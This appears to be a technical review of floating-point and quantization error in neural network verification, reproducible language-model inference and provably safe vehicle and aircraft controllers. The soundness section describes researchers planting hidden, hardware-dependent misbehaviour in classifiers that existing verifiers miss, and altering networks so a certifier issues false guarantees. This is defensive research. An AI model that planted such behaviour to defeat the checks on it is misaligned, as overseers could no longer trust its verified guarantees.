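A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent that sets its size, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. The 32-bit format has 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a tie between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the usual rounding rule picks the lower number. So

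(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

The same thing happens with smaller numbers when the format has fewer bits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use and that has only 8 significant bits. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half the gap, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again for the same reason.

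Programmers rarely control the order in which a device adds numbers. A graphics processor may divide one sum among thousands of parallel units and merge the partial sums in its own pattern, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers one after another. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents a language model whose training others can check step by step, therefore distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on one machine, and a reproducible one also does so across different hardware.

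Software adds more variation. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that software may switch between several algorithms for the same layer, merge neighbouring layers to save time, or use a maths library that rounds exponentials slightly differently. Most verifiers read a network from a file in the ONNX format, which doesn't record the order of operations, so the file can't be used to determine what the device will compute.

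### Theoretical and practical soundness

This gap can make verification unsound. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about a trained network.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given the device's number format, rounding rule and possible orders of operations. Doing the verifier's calculations in exact arithmetic ensures only theoretical soundness, because the device still rounds.

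The earlier sum shows how interval analysis can fail when the device does the operations in a different order. Interval analysis rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. If it adds 1 to 16,777,216 first, it gets an interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0 to 2, which contains both possible results, 0 and 1. If it subtracts first, every step is exact and the interval contains only 1. A device that adds first outputs 0, which is outside that interval.

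Szász and colleagues proved that the interval computed by interval analysis always contains the exact sum. It also contains the device's result if the device adds in one fixed order and the analysis uses the same order, precision and rounding. But if the device may add in any order, there are always some inputs and some order of analysis for which the interval misses a possible result. The linear bounds and zonotopes in existing verifiers have the same weakness.

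Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest possible result, and there are too many orders to try them all. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and a neuron may add thousands. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

To test existing verifiers, researchers planted hidden behaviour in a classifier for handwritten digits. Each altered network worked normally on some devices and gave wrong answers on others, depending on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of images correctly when processing them in groups of ten, but only 0.11% when processing them one at a time.

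All eight verifiers in the test missed the behaviour that depended on precision. There were also three networks whose behaviour depended on order:

| Verifiers | Easiest to detect | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Detected | Missed | Missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder network to luck, because their theorems rule out a general guarantee for these methods. The hardest network never showed the faulty behavior on the eight combinations of hardware and software they tried, but some orders of addition would trigger it.

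These failures need an attacker who can alter the network and knows something about the device, so they don't show how often an honestly trained network receives a false guarantee.

### False certificates for ordinary and altered networks

Murray studied this question for the Lipschitz check, which certifies a decision when the margin is larger than any drop a small input change could cause. The check usually overestimates that drop, so its certificates might have held despite rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that other researchers had formally proved correct.

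The slack wasn't always enough. For each of three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found 30 inputs with false certificates, meaning that the network put a nearby input in a different class although the certifier had ruled this out. These certificates covered only tiny changes, with radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Changing one pixel by one brightness level (1/255) moves an image by about 0.004, at least 2,000 times these radii. At the radii researchers normally certify for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

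When the same networks ran in 16-bit floating point, the false certificates had radii of 0.0004 to 0.009, so some covered a one-level change in a pixel.

Murray then altered the networks' parameters to make the rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving their behaviour in exact arithmetic almost unchanged. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the network put in a different class. The altered Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 204 and 370 such images, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those certified. The true numbers may be higher because the search wasn't exhaustive.

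A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't tell the altered networks from the originals, because it never examines the rounding errors.

### Adding rounding to the proof

Murray's remedy keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant L and adds two allowances for rounding. With m̂ for the margin that the device computes, the condition is

m̂ > Lε + E₀ + E₁

E₀ bounds how much rounding can change the gap between two logits at the original input, and E₁ bounds the change at every input within ε of it. The condition has the same form as the quantized margin test m̂ > Lε + 4η, except that E₀ and E₁ each replace 2η of the 4η.

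To find the allowances, the certifier works forward through the layers. Each layer can stretch the error it receives, and its own additions and multiplications introduce more. When a neuron adds n products, the new error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values)

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹¹ for the 16-bit format that Murray tested. If 784 products have absolute values that add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0005 at 32 bits but 4.7 at 16 bits.

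This formula holds for every order of addition, so it avoids the problem with interval analysis, though Murray's computer-checked version of the proof covers only addition from first to last. The formula fails if a number becomes too large for the format, so the certifier also checks at each layer that no input within ε can cause this.

The drawback is that fewer inputs pass. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

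| Data | Assuming exact arithmetic | Including rounding | Including rounding, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic, which has extremely small rounding errors, and measured how far the 32-bit activations were from the 64-bit ones. This method replaces part of the worst-case estimate with a measurement and is still sound. It suits testing before deployment, when an engineer can do the extra run.

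CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images are large compared with the radius being certified. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the allowance for input changes grows with ε, so rounding takes up more of the margin on CIFAR-10. The size of the network isn't the reason, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

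The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified none of the altered networks' decisions at the usual radii. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic because its bounds on rounding error are too large there. Its theory covers fully connected networks with activation functions that add no rounding error, such as ReLU, but it doesn't apply to chips that depart from standard floating-point rules.

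A proof about quantization can include rounding in a similar way. If η bounds the difference between two networks' logits in exact arithmetic, and rounding changes each network's logits by at most ρ, the computed logits differ by at most η + 2ρ, so the margin must exceed 2η + 4ρ. With η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.104. If the quantized network uses only integer arithmetic and the proof models it exactly, only the reference network's rounding has to be added, and the threshold is 0.102.

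### When integers avoid the problem

Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the total as long as the total fits in the available bits. An 8-bit network usually multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit *accumulator*, which holds the running total.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, calculate how many products the accumulator can add without overflowing. If weights stay between −127 and 127 and activations between −128 and 127, no product exceeds 16,256 in absolute value. Adding 131,072 of them gives at most about 2.13 billion, just below the accumulator's limit of 2.15 billion. The widest layer in the networks they tested has 2,048 channels, so the sums in those networks were far below this limit.

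Chips handle overflow differently. If the total *wraps around* like a clock passing twelve, as in Aster's fixed-point programs, the order of addition still doesn't matter. If the total *saturates*, stopping at the largest value the format allows, the order can change the result.

Some x86 processors, the family in most desktop computers and servers, have an instruction that adds products in pairs and limits each pair's sum to 32,767. Take the products 18,000, 18,900, −10,000 and −5,000, which add up to 21,900. If the instruction pairs the two positive products, their sum of 36,900 is cut to 32,767, and the total is 17,767. If it pairs each positive product with a negative one, neither sum exceeds the limit and the total is correct. A newer Intel instruction avoids this problem by adding the products directly into a 32-bit total.

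Engineers can also prevent overflow by training a quantized network so that its totals are guaranteed to fit in a small accumulator. *A2Q* (2023) introduced a method for this.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested reproducibility on Raspberry Pi computers, which use ARM processors. When they ran a small image classifier in 32-bit floating point, changing only the arithmetic software changed the exact outputs on all 1,000 test images, although the predicted class never changed. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs with both kinds of software and on three processor designs. Two larger 8-bit classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also gave identical outputs for 500 photographs each on two processors that probably used different multiplication instructions.

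Two processors can produce identical outputs that are still wrong. The 8-bit versions of the larger networks put 40 and 34 of the 500 photographs in a different class from their 32-bit versions, and these changes were exactly the same on both processors. Integer arithmetic therefore lets one proof cover many devices, but the proof still has to bound the quantization error.

### The floating-point steps that remain

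Many networks called 8-bit or 4-bit still use floating point. If only the weights are quantized, the activations and sums usually stay in floating point, so the order of addition can still change the result. Even when the multiplications use integers, software often uses floating point to convert between scales, normalize activations and compute softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

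Quantizing only part of a network doesn't make the rest reproducible. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra quantized only the input to their small classifier, the first layer's outputs became identical in both kinds of software. But the second convolutional layer received ordinary floating-point numbers, and its outputs differed again.

Dynamic scales can also make the result for one input depend on the other inputs processed with it. If they all share one scale, a large activation from one input changes the rounding of the others. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, measured this with a model that turns text into a vector. With dynamic 8-bit quantization, the numbers in the vector changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were processed in the same group. In 32-bit floating point, changing the size of the group changed them by only about 0.0000001.

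An error bound still holds here if it uses the largest possible scale across every input that could share the group, but not if it is computed from one input's own activations.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) shows how to remove floating point entirely from a language model. The software stores each scale as an integer and a number of binary places, so converting between scales takes one multiplication and one shift. It uses integer arithmetic to calculate the square roots for normalization, and looks up the exponentials for softmax in a precomputed table. For the results to be reproducible, the software also has to fix the number of bits, the rounding rule, the behaviour on overflow and the order of the steps that round.

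A model with 500 million parameters produced identical outputs on ARM and x86 processors. A model with 107 billion parameters, split across three machines, matched a run on a single machine bit for bit. But the integer and floating-point versions of the smaller model produced different tokens at three of the 512 positions tested in a text, all of them near-ties.

The method isn't a way to save memory or time. It stores about 19 bits of information per weight, and the integer codes for the larger model take 427 gigabytes, or 4 bytes per parameter. Karim reports no speed advantage over ordinary floating point.

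### Near-ties in language models

Rounding differences matter more when a model generates text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so people often expect it to give the same answer every time.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts handled together). They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In bfloat16, the standard deviation across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,200 tokens for the length of the answer to the same problem. Both figures were zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, 32-bit arithmetic only reduced the standard deviation of accuracy, from 1.04 points in bfloat16 to 0.12.

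In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different setting, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead, and the rest of the answer continued from that word.

Changing only the number format can have the same effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 with FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits instead of 8, using the same model, prompt and hardware for each comparison. Across six models and three sets of problems, the two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

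For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 answers to mathematics problems differed. In 30 of these, the two highest logits in bfloat16 were exactly equal at the first token that differed. In the answers that matched, the gap between the two highest logits was typically about 5.9 at comparable points. The errors in the model's hidden layers were about as large in both groups, so the gap was a much better guide than error size to where the text would change. A fixed rule for breaking exact ties can make the choice of token repeatable on one device.

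Average accuracy can hide these changes, as it does with quantization. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 27% of the mathematics problems in one format and 28% in the other, but 19% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Only 2% of answers switched for a Llama model that solved 66% of the problems.

Du and colleagues recalculated TinyLlama's final layer in 32 bits whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. This raised the number of identical answers from 41 to 63 out of 100 and added less than 4% to the running time. Recalculating the final layer for every token took about 2.5 times as long and gave only 60 identical answers, because it also changed choices that had previously agreed. Neither method removes errors from earlier layers. The selective method also stopped helping when the system processed eight or more prompts together.

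## How much error can a safety-critical system tolerate?

In most of the work described so far, researchers picked the permitted error themselves, such as the 0.001 they gave Aster. For a network that controls a vehicle, engineers can instead derive it from a safety proof. They prove that the vehicle stays safe even if every output of the network is off by up to some amount δ, and then use δ as the limit on the combined error from quantization and any other sources.

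T S and colleagues combined a safety analysis with fixed-point errors in this way, but guaranteed safety only for a limited time after the start. Teuber and colleagues extended the guarantee to unlimited time in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

### A robot facing a wall

A simple example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Once per control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, a controller picks the robot's velocity v toward the wall. The robot is safe as long as p never falls below 0.

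The proof starts with a *control envelope*, a rule that defines which actions are safe without choosing between them. If the robot can only move forward, the envelope allows any velocity v from 0 to the maximum for which Tv ≤ p. The distance the robot travels in one cycle, Tv, then can't exceed the distance it has left, p.

The guarantee for unlimited time comes from an *invariant*, a condition that every cycle preserves. Here it is p ≥ 0. If this holds at the start of a cycle and the controller picks an allowed velocity, it also holds at the end, which is the start of the next cycle. By induction it holds forever. In *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, the claim has the form

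starting conditions → [(controller; motion)*] p ≥ 0

The star stands for any number of cycles, and the square brackets mean that the claim covers every possible run.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) showed that a network is safe if, whenever the invariant holds, its output is an action the envelope allows. An ordinary network verifier can check this without analysing the motion, because the proof about the envelope already covers that. However, the method assumed exact arithmetic.

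### Adding errors to the proof

Teuber and colleagues insert an extra step between the controller and the motion:

v := v + ε, where |ε| ≤ δ

The error ε can take any value in this range and change from one cycle to the next. The resulting model is a game between two players. Demon picks the actions and tries to keep the robot safe, while Angel picks the errors and tries to make it crash.

Demon loses with the forward-only envelope because the only velocity allowed at the wall is 0, so any positive error pushes the robot into the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the crash, because a constant error of 0.01 metres per second would move the robot 36 metres in an hour. Adding bits doesn't fix this unless it makes the error exactly zero. Letting the robot reverse does, because it can then choose a velocity of −δ or lower at the wall.

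The first check is whether the envelope leaves room for errors. In every state that satisfies the invariant, and for every possible sensor error, there must be an action that stays allowed under any output error. The second check is whether the network always outputs such an action. Both are formulas about real numbers that software can in principle always decide. The first check can be too strict, because it may fail on a state that the system never reaches.

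The robot's controller uses the formula

v = M − 100 / (p + 10)

With M = 10, the velocity at the wall is exactly 0, which leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, it is −0.5, so the output can be off by up to 0.5 if the sensor is perfect and each cycle lasts one second. But if the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.25, the controller computes 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256, and the output can be off by only slightly more than 0.25. Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot is safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor reading and the output.

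This output tolerance must cover the motor's error as well as the error from quantization. If the actual velocity can differ from the commanded velocity by 0.1, only 0.15 is left for rounding.

The last step is to give the error budget to Daisy, the precision tuner. A 32-bit version of the robot controller had a worst-case error of about 0.000005, almost 50,000 times smaller than necessary, so Daisy could reduce the widths to at most 17 bits.

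The proof also covers a controller that changes its precision at run time. Angel may choose a different error in every cycle, so it doesn't matter how or why the precision changes, as long as the error stays within δ at every precision the device can select. The bound in the section on run-time precision guarantees this for every policy.

### Cars and aircraft

The first realistic case is a cruise controller that follows another car and picks an acceleration between full braking and a maximum. An earlier proof had shown that its network was safe in exact arithmetic, but the envelope had no tolerance for errors, because it allowed the car to get so close that only full braking could prevent a crash and relied on the car braking at exactly that rate.

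A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 40 metres. If an error of 1 m/s² weakens the braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to allow for this kind of error, proved the new version safe, and verified the existing network against it.

They also tested a cruise controller that chooses between three actions, and two networks from a system that tells pilots how to change their vertical speed to avoid a collision. In the table of results, "bits" is the width required when every value has the same width, and "cycles" is the running time of the mixed-precision version on an FPGA.

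| Controller | Permitted error δ | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Bits | Tuning time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 1.8 h | 656 |

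Allowing for errors made verification 4.6 times slower for the first controller but at most 45% slower for the others. The method checks a value of δ that the engineer proposes, so finding the largest value that works may take several attempts. This is practical because each check takes minutes and the tuning takes hours.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the vehicle. It also requires an envelope, which can be hard to design by hand, though *CESAR* (2023) presents a way to generate envelopes automatically. For the aircraft, the proof covers only two networks from a larger set, and the full set is unsafe.

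Network size is another limit. The networks in the table have only about 260 to 270 neurons. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reduces a driving network to two layers of 16 neurons because verification time grows exponentially with size.

Engineers can also use an error bound to speed up the safety analysis. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (2023) replaced a cruise controller that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of 5, and proved that their outputs differ by at most 1.0234. Widening the small network's output range by this amount covers every output the original could produce. Analyzing the car's motion then took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4.

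### When does a flip matter?

The three-action cruise controller is a classifier that chooses between full braking, constant speed and acceleration. As with other classifiers, no positive δ can rule out flips near a decision boundary, so Teuber and colleagues ask where the flips happen.

If each score can be off by 0.01, errors can reverse the order of two actions whose scores are within 0.02 of each other. A sound proof must show that both actions are safe in every state where this can happen. With a large gap to the car in front, for example, accelerating now or one cycle later may be equally safe. When only braking is safe, its score must exceed every other score by more than 0.02.

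CoMPAQt guarantees that the device makes the same decision as the reference network. The closed-loop proof allows the decision to differ but rules out every unsafe one, including any that the reference network would have made.

A flip rate is a poor measure of danger. At one decision per second, a rate of 0.1% means an average of 3.6 flips an hour, but it doesn't show whether any of them would cause a crash.

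Flips also tend to come in groups. A static quantized network always makes the same decision for the same input, so a car that stays in a region where the quantized and original networks disagree will get the changed action in every cycle rather than in one out of a thousand. Braking one cycle late may add a few metres to the stopping distance, but failing to brake for 50 cycles is much more serious.

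The effect of a flipped decision depends on the feedback between the network and the vehicle. A car that brakes late gets closer to the car in front, which may move the next input away from the boundary and make the network brake. In other systems the effect grows, as it did in the ACAS Xu simulations. In the vertical system, the current advisory also determines which network runs next, so a flip changes both the aircraft's path and the network that makes the next decision.

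When quantization flips one of a vehicle's decisions, it can change the states the vehicle reaches later. Tests on separate inputs miss this effect because each test ends after one decision. Simulations of whole journeys include it, but only for the journeys simulated. A proof with an invariant covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the vehicle reaches only because of earlier flips.

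### Responding to a doubtful input

When a margin test fails at run time, the device can recompute the answer with more precision, but the vehicle keeps following its previous command until the new answer is ready. If the reference network takes 10 milliseconds and running time is proportional to computation, CoMPAQt's longest sequence takes about 18 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers about half a metre in that time. The control cycle in the safety proof has to be long enough to include this delay.

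Another option is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. A *monitor* checks whether the envelope allows the network's action and, if not, uses the simpler controller's action instead. For the forward-only robot, the main check needs just one multiplication and one comparison. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) applies a run-time monitor to a neural cruise controller. The VeriPhy tool generates verified monitors with fallback controllers.

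Teuber and colleagues describe VeriPhy's guarantee as applying around the controller rather than to the controller itself. This is useful for adaptive precision because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answer. The proof holds even if the network is too large to verify or its bit-widths come from a learned controller with no guarantee of its own.

The fallback has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. If the fallback is to brake, the car must have enough room to stop when braking begins. The fallback's commands can also contain errors, which was the problem with the original cruise-control envelope. A monitor that intervenes too often makes the car brake unnecessarily, and an aircraft can't simply stop.

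A third response is to warn a person. The device can do this almost instantly, but the warning helps only if it comes early enough for the person to understand the situation and act, which may take several seconds. If two aircraft approach each other at 400 m/s and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, they get 2 kilometres closer before the pilot acts.

Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a system should indicate the level of confidence in its output and monitor whether that level stays within set limits. A margin test for quantization provides only part of this information, because it doesn't check whether the reference network is correct.

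### What aviation guidance requires

The main aviation standard in preparation is ARP6983 / ED-324, a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE. Under it, engineers verify the trained model and the deployed model separately. They first design, train and test the model, then write a description of it that is precise enough to implement without ambiguity. Finally, they implement the model on the target hardware and test it again.

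The main requirement for the implementation is *semantics preservation*, which *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes as preserving the trained model's behaviour on the final hardware. The standard does not prescribe a method, so the company applying for approval has to justify how large a difference in behaviour it allows.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) proposes basing the permitted difference between the trained and deployed models on the margin by which the trained model passes its tests. One of the paper's networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test data was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so by this measure the deployed version could differ from it by about 0.44. But the network also had to explain at least 0.83 of the variation in weight, and it explained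 only 0.841. This reduced the permitted difference to 0.008.

The table shows the largest difference between the trained 32-bit network and each lower-precision version across 4,288 test samples.

| Format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
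| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

A second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, had an error limit of 0.015. Quantizing it changed its output by at most 0.002 with 16-bit integers and at most 0.03 with 12-bit integers.

These differences were measured on samples and are not proven bounds. Valot and colleagues ran the lower-precision versions only on a server, and tested 32-bit code on the embedded processor. A sound error bound could replace the measured difference, but the limit would still come from average accuracy on test data, not from an analysis of how errors affect the aircraft.

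They also define four levels at which a deployed model can match the trained one. The lowest requires only the same mathematical formulas, and the next also requires the same number formats. The third fixes the order of every operation, and the highest requires identical output bits. To meet the highest level, engineers would have to quantize a model first and then verify the quantized version.

### The status of each document

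EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024 and proposed a third on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned to make a second proposal in 2026 that would apply them to specific areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

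In the second issue of the concept paper, the objectives for implementation apply again when engineers move an approved model to a new chip or change the software that runs it, but those for training generally don't. The paper lists four kinds of change to an approved model: where it is used, what it is used for, the software used to develop it, and the platform that runs it. None of these covers a model that changes its precision from one input to the next.

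ARP6983 / ED-324 is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only functions whose failure would have at most moderate consequences, up to the third-highest of aviation's five assurance levels. A collision-avoidance network could fall outside this scope.

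The draft also covers only "non-adaptive" models. The presentation explains this as a ban on learning after deployment and doesn't mention numerical precision. A network with fixed weights that switches between 8 and 16 bits doesn't learn, so the rule might not exclude it. The draft allows several models to be approved as a single unit, which could suit a system like CoMPAQt with a few prepared versions and a fixed rule for switching between them. A learned controller with a quintillion possible settings would be much harder to approve.

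The relevant specification for AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. According to UL Solutions, a safety certification company, it also covers confidence in the software used to develop AI and measures to take after deployment. ISO's public summary doesn't mention numerical precision.

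An example from BSI, the British standards organisation, applies the specification to a network that recognises traffic signs, and assumes that a separate analysis covers faults in the hardware and software that run the network. Engineers could leave quantization out of both analyses, because it is a deliberate change to the network that they often make when preparing it for a particular chip. Anyone following this example would need to state in the safety case which analysis covers the quantization error.
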